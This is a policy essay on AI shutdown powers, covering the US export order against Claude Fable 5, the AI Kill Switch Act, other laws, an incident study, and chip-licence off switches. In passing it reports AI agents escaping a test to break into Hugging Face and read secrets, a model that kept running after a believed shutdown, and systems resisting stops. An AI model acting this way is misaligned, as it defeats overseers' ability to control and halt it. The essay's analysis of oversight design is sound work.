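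On 26 June OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It complied but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but said on X that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as CNA reports. The voluntary scheme is voluntary only in a limited sense if, as Kessler later said, companies now know that the government has tools to use against those that ignore it.

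### What the shutdown cost

Legion LegalTech, which builds software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, called its loss "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A company asking a judge for urgent help has reason to use strong language. Fable had been on sale for three days, and Opus 4.8 was still available, so most customers lost only the difference between the two models. If that made a programmer 5% slower over the twelve weekdays of the shutdown, they would lose about five hours of work. The total across many customers could still be large, and security teams that had relied on Mythos 5 may have lost more.

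FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimates the ban's effect on Anthropic. The forecast of yearly revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, and the ban mainly made bad outcomes worse. Before the order, FutureSearch saw a one-in-ten chance that the company would be worth less than $750 billion three months after selling shares to the public. That threshold fell to $627 billion during the ban and recovered to about $720 billion afterwards. These are one forecaster's judgements, not measured losses, but the pattern is plausible because investors still knew after the ban that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product at short notice.

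Anthropic's share prospectus also warns investors that similar restrictions could return and damage the company's reputation whatever the outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). This risk lasts as long as the government has the power to stop a model.

### Precaution or punishment?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and in February the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage. Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. In March a judge temporarily blocked the designation, according to Reuters' *US judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting for now* (2026).

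A government lawyer made the Pentagon's own argument in court, saying that Anthropic might secretly alter its software if it disliked what the military was doing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it harder to see the two disputes as separate when, two days after the export order, he boasted that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and wrote that every passing day proved it right.

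Critics also thought the government was treating Claude Fable 5 selectively. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, by thezvi, quotes the AI policy commentator Dean Ball, who couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

There is evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, which had little to gain from a ban. A department other than the Pentagon issued the order and lifted it in under three weeks, while the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic continued. The government also had OpenAI limit its next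 release, though by request rather than by order.

On the public evidence, a sincere but hasty security decision seems more likely than a plan to punish the company. Ill feeling may still have affected how quickly officials lost patience with Anthropic and how broad they made the order. According to The Decoder, one official told Axios that some colleagues had wanted to give the company a chance and that "they screwed us". Only internal records could show how much this mattered. Because the department published neither a standard nor its evidence, it had no good way to rebut the charge that it was punishing Anthropic, even if that charge was false.

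### A precedent that some people welcomed

Some people who fear advanced AI were pleased with the order. Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about AI risk, calls it a "clown show" with a boneheaded rationale in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, but he welcomes it because nobody can now claim that a government would never halt an AI model.

He is right about political will. Before June 2026, people could reasonably doubt that the US government would interrupt a leading company's main product, but it then did so with one letter. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that requires a transparent process and technical evidence. Several bills now attempt to create such a law.

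The order shows less about whether a government could halt a dangerous model that was harder to reach. Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and its American cloud partners controlled, and Anthropic obeyed at once while objecting in public. Anthropic said Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, but that model comes from a Chinese company that publishes its model weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of such a model, and a letter from Lutnick would not shut those copies down.

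## Bills that would let governments order an AI shutdown

In June 2026, the US government used export rules to take Claude Fable 5 offline, although those rules were not written for stopping an AI system. Six weeks later, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives. The Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a large AI system. This would be centralised control by an outside authority, as in June, but with listed triggers and a right of appeal. In early October 2026, the bill was still before a House subcommittee, and Moran was its only cosponsor.

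### What companies would have to build

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it operates such a system, offers it to others over the internet, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

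The revenue test may have a gap. It counts revenue "from such technology", and Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025 because it didn't exist yet. If the phrase means one particular model, every new model would be exempt until at least the January after its launch. If it means a company's large models in general, revenue from Anthropic's older models would probably have brought Fable under the bill. The broader reading fits the bill's purpose better, and the department could settle the question in its required annual update of the definitions.

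Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to make covered companies maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce answers
- end users' access to the system
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* presents some of these as requirements, but the bill would let the department reject them after considering them.

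The company's own engineers would carry out a shutdown order, and Anadolu Agency notes that officials would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance, for example by audit or inspection. Such a check could have been useful in July, when OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of its research model but found another one running six days later.

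### What would count as an emergency

The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither would have to agree, so one person would hold the power. The Secretary would first have to determine that at least one of these incidents had occurred:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
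- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The loss-of-control trigger is very broad. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but doesn't limit the trigger to them. A chatbot that had learned to flatter people to keep them talking might also meet it, because it might be pursuing an unintended goal. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but a Secretary who wanted to act against a particular model could probably find grounds.

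The damage threshold, by contrast, looks precise but would be hard to apply quickly. Estimates of the cost of Uganda's internet shutdown ranged from $0.57 million to about $380 million, so experts could argue for weeks over whether an incident had reached $100 million. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* similarly argues that officials under time pressure may be unable to check whether triggers tied to legal instruments have been met.

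The bill is also narrower than its sponsors suggest. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the Secretary could act only after an incident. If a laboratory test showed that a model could design a deadly virus, the Secretary couldn't act until something went wrong outside the laboratory. The demonstration that led to the order against Fable probably wouldn't have qualified as an incident either. However, the bill doesn't change the export rules, so the Commerce Department could avoid the new procedure by sending another letter like the one in June.

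### Appeals and penalties

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Fable was back on sale 19 days after the June order, so a similar shutdown could end before the court ruled.

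Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company earning $500 million a year would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so paying the fine might be cheaper than shutting down. It probably couldn't keep refusing for long, though, because the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene.

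### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, which may be why the bill is poorly suited to the breach.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents were taking a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the Secretary had no power to act. The government could reply that the agents broke into a real company's servers, which were not part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment, and the agents had left their controlled environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could decide either way.

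The main model's unreleased status matters less. OpenAI sells other large models, which would presumably make it a covered company, and a system can be covered before anyone sells it. Coverage of the research model would depend on whether it took more than $100 million of computing to develop. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also took part in the attack.

Even if the bill had applied, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the attack had ended a week before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so if that period had started on 20 July, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August. The time to intervene was 27 June, after OpenAI's first security alert, but the testing exclusion would almost certainly have applied then.

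The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and a company that risked a shutdown order whenever they succeeded might test less. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on reporting AI incidents, has a narrower exception. One type of incident it covers, quoted by Perez, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, except in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was meant to elicit attacks on software, not deception of OpenAI, so this exception probably wouldn't have applied. Congress could copy SB 53's wording, or end the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside its test.

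The same breach also fits poorly within the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems, then applied it to the underlying models without adapting it. Only one of its four kinds of harm, serious harm to property or the environment, could plausibly describe what happened to Hugging Face. A shutdown power is of little use if an incident doesn't meet the definition that activates it. Such gaps may be common. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested eight criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten real and constructed cases, and identified design patterns that cause incidents to be systematically missed.

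### Other proposals and existing laws

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let companies decide when to use it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul objected, which stopped the attempt but shows little about how the Senate would vote. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He also proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

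Leaving shutdown decisions to companies keeps the power away from officials who might abuse it. But OpenAI could have stopped its tests on 27 June and chose not to, so a law that only required companies to have a shutdown switch wouldn't have changed the outcome.

Other laws and bills differ mainly in who decides and how early they can act:

| Measure | Who could decide on a stop | Grounds | Status in early October 2026 |
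|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already occurred | In subcommittee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | The company | Left to the company | Fast-track attempt blocked |
| California S.B. 1047 | The developer | Conditions that it sets out in advance | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | European Commission | Risks from the model | Law since 2024 |
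| South Korea's informatization law | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Law, with this power dating from 2020 |
| Vietnam's AI law | State agencies | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |

The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest daily fine under the American bill. The EU law also requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button for the people who oversee them in use, but Perez observes that no public authority may press it.

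South Korea's law lets officials act on an imminent danger to life or body, whereas the American bill makes them wait until an incident has occurred. The South Korean law is a form of distributed control with k = 1, since any agency head can demand a shutdown and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no agency is specifically responsible. Each agency head might assume that another would act, like the riders at Davis station.

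Most AI rules don't provide for stopping an AI system. Perez found a binding stop requirement in only seven of the forty instruments he surveyed. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September recommends internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and doesn't mention halting a system.

### How often is the missing piece a legal power?

A new power to order shutdowns would help most if people already had the technical means to stop harmful systems and lacked only the authority. Perez tested this in a study of reported AI incidents. He started with 1,480 incidents from a public database, used 80 to develop his method, and had two language models code the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

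It would be easy to mistake the 80% in which nothing stopped the system, or 972 incidents, for the share in which no stop was usable, but that share is much smaller:

| What the coding found | Incidents | Share of 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but the technology or the authority was missing | 632 | 52% |
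| No stop was possible even in principle | 0 | 0% |

Perez counted a stop as available if somebody could have activated it, either with a switch or through a legal power. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. For example, when a security robot knocked into a child at a shopping centre, the centre took its robots out of service within days, but Perez still recorded the incident as one without a stop.

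The distinction between a stop that was available but unused and one that did not exist is uncertain. The two models agreed on the feasibility categories, which include this distinction, in only about 60% of incidents, compared with 80% on whether and how a stop had happened. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had set beforehand and decided the hard cases himself.

Of the 632 incidents with a gap, authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. This result depends partly on how Perez coded the spread of deepfakes and other generated content. He treated it as a legal gap because victims lacked a remedy that worked across borders, but he acknowledges that someone who stressed how hard it is to filter such content could call many of these gaps technical. A power to shut down a whole model would also be a clumsy remedy for one deepfake.

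The result was reversed for agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in five. This supports the part of the American bill that would make companies build the means to stop their systems. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so there is very little evidence about the systems the bill mainly concerns. The data also end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, and include only two cases of a system resisting being stopped.

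Public authorities already stop some AI systems under older laws. Agencies accounted for 58 of the 241 stops and courts for 41. In 2021, for instance, California suspended a company's permit to test driverless cars. These authorities had a licence to suspend or a lawsuit to decide, but a general-purpose AI model in the United States usually has no such licence.

### Abuse, lost services and false confidence

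The American bill would give the Secretary a lot of discretion. An order could require a company to shut down a model and to suspend accounts that the Secretary considered a risk, and a government might use the second power against its critics. The Secretary could issue an order only after an incident, and the order would have to be proportionate, but the loss-of-control trigger is loosely defined and the company would have to obey before anyone reviewed the decision. These safeguards would probably restrain a hasty official better than a determined one. The bill is still an improvement on the June letter, which gave Anthropic no reasons.

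A proper order could also do serious harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about disruption to businesses that depend on a model. The $500 million threshold would exempt a small firm that sells prescribing software from building a switch, but its software would still fail if it ran on a model that the government shut down.

Moving users to an earlier version can reduce the damage, and most of Fable's customers could go back to Opus 4.8. But an earlier version may have the same fault, so a hospital would be safer with another company's model or a procedure that needs no AI. Perez recommends legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running during an AI shutdown, such as sorting emergency patients or authorising payments. As long as the shutdown power existed, these organisations would have to pay for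 staff and training that they might never need.

The term "kill switch" may also make people expect too much. The model is only one place to halt an agent, and Perez notes that the bill doesn't cover the servers agents run on, the chips or the power supply. It also doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown. The breakers at the Salem nuclear plant opened correctly two days before they failed, so even a recent test doesn't guarantee that a switch will work, but an untested one deserves even less trust. Companies could practise by briefly moving a small share of users to a backup.

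The bill's thresholds leave out cheaply trained models, models with little revenue, and many copies of models whose weights anyone can download, and a dangerous system could be among them. Starting with the largest companies is still reasonable, because they can afford to comply and new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in their models. The department could later extend the definitions by rule, which would help it keep up with the technology but would also let the Secretary expand their own power without a vote in Congress.

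### Safeguards and what they cost in speed

Perez proposes that an emergency order should give its reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary, and state the conditions for restarting. The American bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting. The Secretary would have to explain an order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the explanation and does not require it to be public.

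How much time a safeguard costs depends mainly on whether it applies before or after the stop. The delays below are rough estimates:

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Delay if it comes before the stop | Drawback if it comes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | Stopping a model for a hidden motive | Hours | The public has to wait for an explanation |
| Time limit | Keeping a model off after the danger has passed | None | The model may return before it is safe |
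| Review by a court | Going beyond the law | Hours to days | A wrongful stop lasts until the ruling |
| Outside verification | Inventing or exaggerating evidence | Days | A wrongful stop lasts until the experts report |

On 19 July, OpenAI's agents began reading its stored secrets less than six hours after the security alert. A court hearing the next morning would have been too late to prevent this. METR's investigators later spent six days at OpenAI, so an investigation can take even longer. It would be better to let one official order a stop for, say, 72 hours and apply slower safeguards, such as a court hearing, during that time. A mistaken order would then interrupt customers' service for three days, unless a judge extended it.

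The official who orders a shutdown shouldn't be able to renew the order alone. Otherwise, a series of short orders could keep a model off for months, as happened with mobile internet in Manipur. Requiring a judge to see new evidence before each extension would make this harder.

Publishing the grounds for a shutdown order can be dangerous if they describe a way around a model's safeguards. Officials could immediately announce the legal basis and the general kind of risk, give the technical evidence to the company and the court, and publish the details after the flaw is fixed.

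Outside experts could check the evidence much faster if they already worked inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed this arrangement, with employee-level access and a right to publish, and Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily committed to it. Connecticut will run a trial from 2027 to 2030 with up to five approved verification organisations, but they won't be able to inspect companies that don't take part. A law could require companies to give this access, though someone would then have to make sure the evaluators didn't become too close to the companies they were checking.

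Companies also need to know that an order is genuine, because a forged one would let an attacker switch off a competitor's or a hospital's AI system. If officials and companies agree beforehand on how to authenticate orders, checking one should take seconds.

Reporting is the slowest step in the US federal bill. A company could take 15 days to tell the government about an incident, even if people were in danger. California's SB 53 requires disclosure within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A similar deadline in the federal bill could save up to two weeks, far more than officials would gain by giving an order without reasons or review.

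## Chip licences and an international off switch

The bills before Congress would reach only companies that have to obey US orders. A company in China, or anyone running a downloaded model, could ignore those orders. Some researchers have therefore proposed building an off switch into the chips that AI runs on. Each chip would need a licence with an expiry date, and would stop or slow down unless someone renewed the licence. If several states had to sign each renewal, no government could keep the chips running on its own, but a few states, or even one, might be able to stop them all by refusing to sign.

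### How a chip would check its licence

Two publications set out the idea of chip licences in early 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a protected circuit on every high-performance data-centre chip. The circuit would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date software and, where required, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) described a similar scheme in which a regulator renews the licences and the chip maker administers them.

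A later design by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works in four steps:

1. A small circuit in the chip generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority.
2. The authority approves the request by signing that number with a secret key.
3. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built into the chip, then adds a fixed amount to the chip's allowance.
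4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the circuit halts the part of the chip that it controls.

The number is new each time, so an owner can't reuse an old licence. Petrie would put thousands of these circuits in every chip, each controlling some small but essential function. Anyone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of them without breaking it. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

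This is a default stop. Petrie's practical reason for it is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place.

The drawback is that chips keep running until they use up their allowance. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop chips by accident. If busy chips had seven-day licences that expired at different times, a refusal to renew would take three and a half days to stop the average chip and a week to stop the last one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July needed only about three days. Hourly licences would stop chips fast enough, but a network failure lasting little more than an hour could stop chips around the world. Chip licences are therefore better suited to halting a training run that takes months than to stopping a runaway agent.

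*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that an expired licence could also just slow the chip down. This would let a hospital's AI service keep answering urgent questions, but a dangerous agent could keep working too. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes a more selective design that could require a licence only for computations of a certain size.

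### What has happened since 2024

Leading chips already had much of the necessary security hardware in 2024, according to CNAS. The iPhone uses similar features to block unauthorised apps. But commercial versions of these features generally aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough.

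The technology still isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that those most useful for a treaty, including enforcement built into chips, were also the least mature. The paper cites an estimate that enough chips would take another four years to come into use. On those figures, a project begun in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

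Congress is closer to passing a weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which hadn't yet passed, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

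The Act would help officials find smuggled chips but wouldn't let them switch any off. Congressman Bill Foster, one of its cosponsors, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). His bill would be much closer to the 2024 proposals.

### How many refusals stop the chips

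Petrie leaves open who should grant the licences, but recommends requiring several independent parties to sign each one, so that a thief can't unlock chips with one stolen key. Sastry and colleagues suggest a similar technique for sharing control over large computations. Regulators, auditors or an international body would hold "votes" and "vetoes", and chips would run only the computations that every holder had signed.

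They compare this with nuclear weapon locks that take more than one authorised person to open. The comparison is limited because a nuclear weapon is meant to stay locked almost all the time, so a missing authorisation rarely matters, whereas a locked chip is useless to its owner.

Suppose that n states hold keys and a renewal needs m signatures. The renewal fails if at least k = n − m + 1 states refuse to sign or cannot be reached, so stopping the chips follows a k-of-n rule. With five states, two refusals block the renewal under a 4-of-5 rule but not under a 3-of-5 rule, because the other three states can still sign.

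The table uses the same arithmetic as we used for the reactor sensors. It assumes that each state independently has a 60% chance of refusing to renew when there is a real danger, and a 2% chance of missing a monthly renewal for an unrelated reason, such as a cyberattack or a change of government.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of stopping a real danger | Average time between accidental stops |
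|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 68% | About 1,070 years |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 91% | About 22 years |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 99% | About 10 months |

Real states wouldn't act independently. Allies tend to vote together, and one cyberattack could silence several of them, so accidental stops under the first two rules would probably be more common than this.

States might also refuse on purpose when there is no danger. Under the 5-of-5 rule, any state could demand something for its signature. Suppose a month without AI chips would cost the other four states $40 billion and the refusing state $1 billion. It could ask for $10 billion, and the others would save money by paying, but it could make the same demand the next month. Under the 4-of-5 rule, it would need an accomplice, because the other four could renew the licences without it. Under the 3-of-5 rule, it would need two accomplices, but two states that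 saw a real danger couldn't stop the other three from renewing.

Requiring more signatures to license the chips reduces the risk that a needed shutdown doesn't happen, but increases the risk of vetoes and extortion. Restarting the chips takes the same number of signatures, so if all five states must sign, any one of them can keep the chips off indefinitely.

For these five states, 4-of-5 looks like the best compromise. It catches most dangers in the example, and no single state can use a veto to force concessions from the others. If two of the five were close allies, however, they could veto together.

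### Who would hold an international off switch?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction, wants states to prepare for a worldwide halt before they need one. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), defines an "Off Switch" as the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI development and use everywhere, possibly for decades. The switch could have several levels, for halts of different lengths or for different AI activities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chip licences as one part of the switch, because governments could use them to halt chips already in use.

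Barnett and Scher mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible authorities, but list the choice among them as an open question. They also leave open how to balance false alarms against missed dangers, and how to prevent someone from using the switch to seize power.

If the Security Council controlled an off switch for AI chips, the effect of a veto would depend on whether the chips ran or stopped by default. The Council needs nine of its 15 votes for a substantive decision, and any of its five permanent members can veto one. If the chips ran until the Council ordered a stop, a permanent member could veto the order to protect its own AI projects, so missed stops would be likely. If the chips needed the Council's approval to keep running, a permanent member could stop all of them with a veto, so false stops would be likely.

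States might also stop one another without sharing any keys. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a situation in which rival states hold back because each can sabotage the other's AI projects. This switch is symmetric, but a state can use it while leaving its own projects running, whereas refusing to renew a shared licence would stop its own chips too. Barnett and Scher consider sabotage likely to escalate into war. They add that each side would need to see the other's projects clearly, and that providing this much access might lead to something like a shared off switch anyway.

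Barnett and Scher argue that a treaty with equal obligations carries less risk of authoritarian rule than a halt imposed by whichever country wins the AI race. That comparison seems right, but Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over computing can itself help authoritarian governments, and think remote shutdown of chips may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. People who share MIRI's view of the danger will accept more risk of abuse than people who consider a catastrophe unlikely.

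### Would attackers gain a new target?

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer wrote that building kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor. Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding such controls, but the danger is real, because a hostile state or misaligned AI that took over the licensing system could stop computers that hospitals and banks depend on.

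The best reply is that no single key has to control everything. If any m of n keys can license the chips, an attacker needs m keys to keep forbidden chips running and must disable n − m + 1 to stop permitted ones. Under the 3-of-5 rule, both attacks require three keys. Under the 5-of-5 rule, unlocking the chips takes five keys, but destroying one is enough to stop them. Petrie also recommends keeping encrypted backup copies in widely separated places and using different keys for different batches of chips. These measures would limit the damage from a theft, but each backup copy would also have to be guarded.

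### Can rival states trust the same chips?

A state that joined the system would need to trust that its chips accepted only the shared keys, because the country that designed them could have added a secret key of its own. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and manufacture, and recommend several layers of checks.

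Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the agreed design. If a manufacturer had altered one chip in 100, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, though inspectors would still have to recognise the change. Ansari argues for making tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors do, because making chips tamper-proof against a state is unrealistic.

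States would also have to look for unlicensed chips. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips before an expected inspection. She says she has no legal expertise, but surprise inspections would clearly be harder to evade.

### Resistance from chip makers and China

The US semiconductor industry's trade association called even location tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it, and that Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Around the start of December, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips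 to use software that can track their location. The announcement suggests political pressure had mattered more than technical difficulty.

Customers would be less willing to accept a licence that can switch off their chips than to accept tracking. CNAS proposes that the government promise wider access to export markets to firms that build in the security features. A chip maker might then accept the licence to reach customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

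That argument is weakest for China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If a domestic chip worked nearly as well, a Chinese company would have little reason to buy one that Washington could switch off. Giving China its own key would answer part of this objection, but under a 5-of-5 rule it would also let China stop American chips, which Congress seems very unlikely to accept.

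Waiting would make an agreement harder. A few allied countries now control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so they could require licences in almost all such chips. Ansari warns that their control may not last much longer than it would take to develop and install the licensing technology.

### Chips already sold and training on many small sites

Even a perfect licence in new chips wouldn't stop older chips from running. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), an earlier paper by Petrie, proposes adding a simpler licence by updating a chip's built-in software. Chips with certain common security features could support it within a year. Manufacturers could install the update on chips awaiting export, and cooperative owners might install it themselves, but smugglers wouldn't.

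Old chips would matter less as new ones came into use. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would provide half of it after one year and an eighth after three. However, developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability, so the remaining unlicensed chips could train better models over time, even while falling further behind the newest chips.

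Shutdown is also harder because developers no longer need to keep all their chips in one place. New training methods can reduce communication between groups of chips by a factor of up to 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. By mid-2025, startups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one run, the sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. If one chip drops out, the others can reorganise and continue, so closing a single site may not end the training.

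Unlike a government order to a data centre, a chip licence works wherever the chip is. A company that spread licensed chips over 50 buildings would still lose the use of them all when the licences expired. Licensing would miss most consumer hardware, such as the graphics chips in gaming computers, because both CNAS and Sastry and colleagues would mostly exempt it to protect ordinary users. Volunteers have pooled such chips before for Folding@home, which simulates proteins. It had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, although its calculations were easier to divide than AI training is.

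So far, models trained this way have performed worse than others of similar size, and the largest companies can use the same methods on far more chips. Licences could therefore restrain the most advanced projects for some time. They would be much less useful against a group that only needed a model as good as last year's best, or that wanted to run copies of an existing one.

### States without chips

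A failure of advanced AI could harm people in countries with hardly any AI chips, and their governments would have no say if only the chip-making states held keys. The supply chain gives those states a strong starting position. CNAS names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as the partners whose support the United States would most need.

Giving each state one key treats them equally, but a state with few chips loses little when they all stop. It could refuse to sign cheaply, or sell its refusal to a larger state that wanted to hurt a rival. Weighting the keys by each state's share of chips reduces this problem. The licences then expire when the states that refuse hold more than the total weight minus the weight needed for renewal. Suppose that five states have weights of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5, and that renewal needs 60 of the 100:

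| State | Weight | Who must join it to stop the chips, with weighted keys | Who must join it under a 3-of-5 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Nobody | Any two others |
| B | 20 | C and D | Any two others |
| C | 15 | B and D | Any two others |
| D | 10 | B and C | Any two others |
| E | 5 | Its refusal never changes the result | Any two others |

With weighting by chips, State A can stop everyone on its own and State E's key has no effect. A country with no chips would have no weight. Weighting by chips also gives the most power to the states that profit most from keeping the chips running, which makes a missed stop more likely. Weighting by population would bring in many of the excluded countries, but the states that own the chips would be less likely to join.

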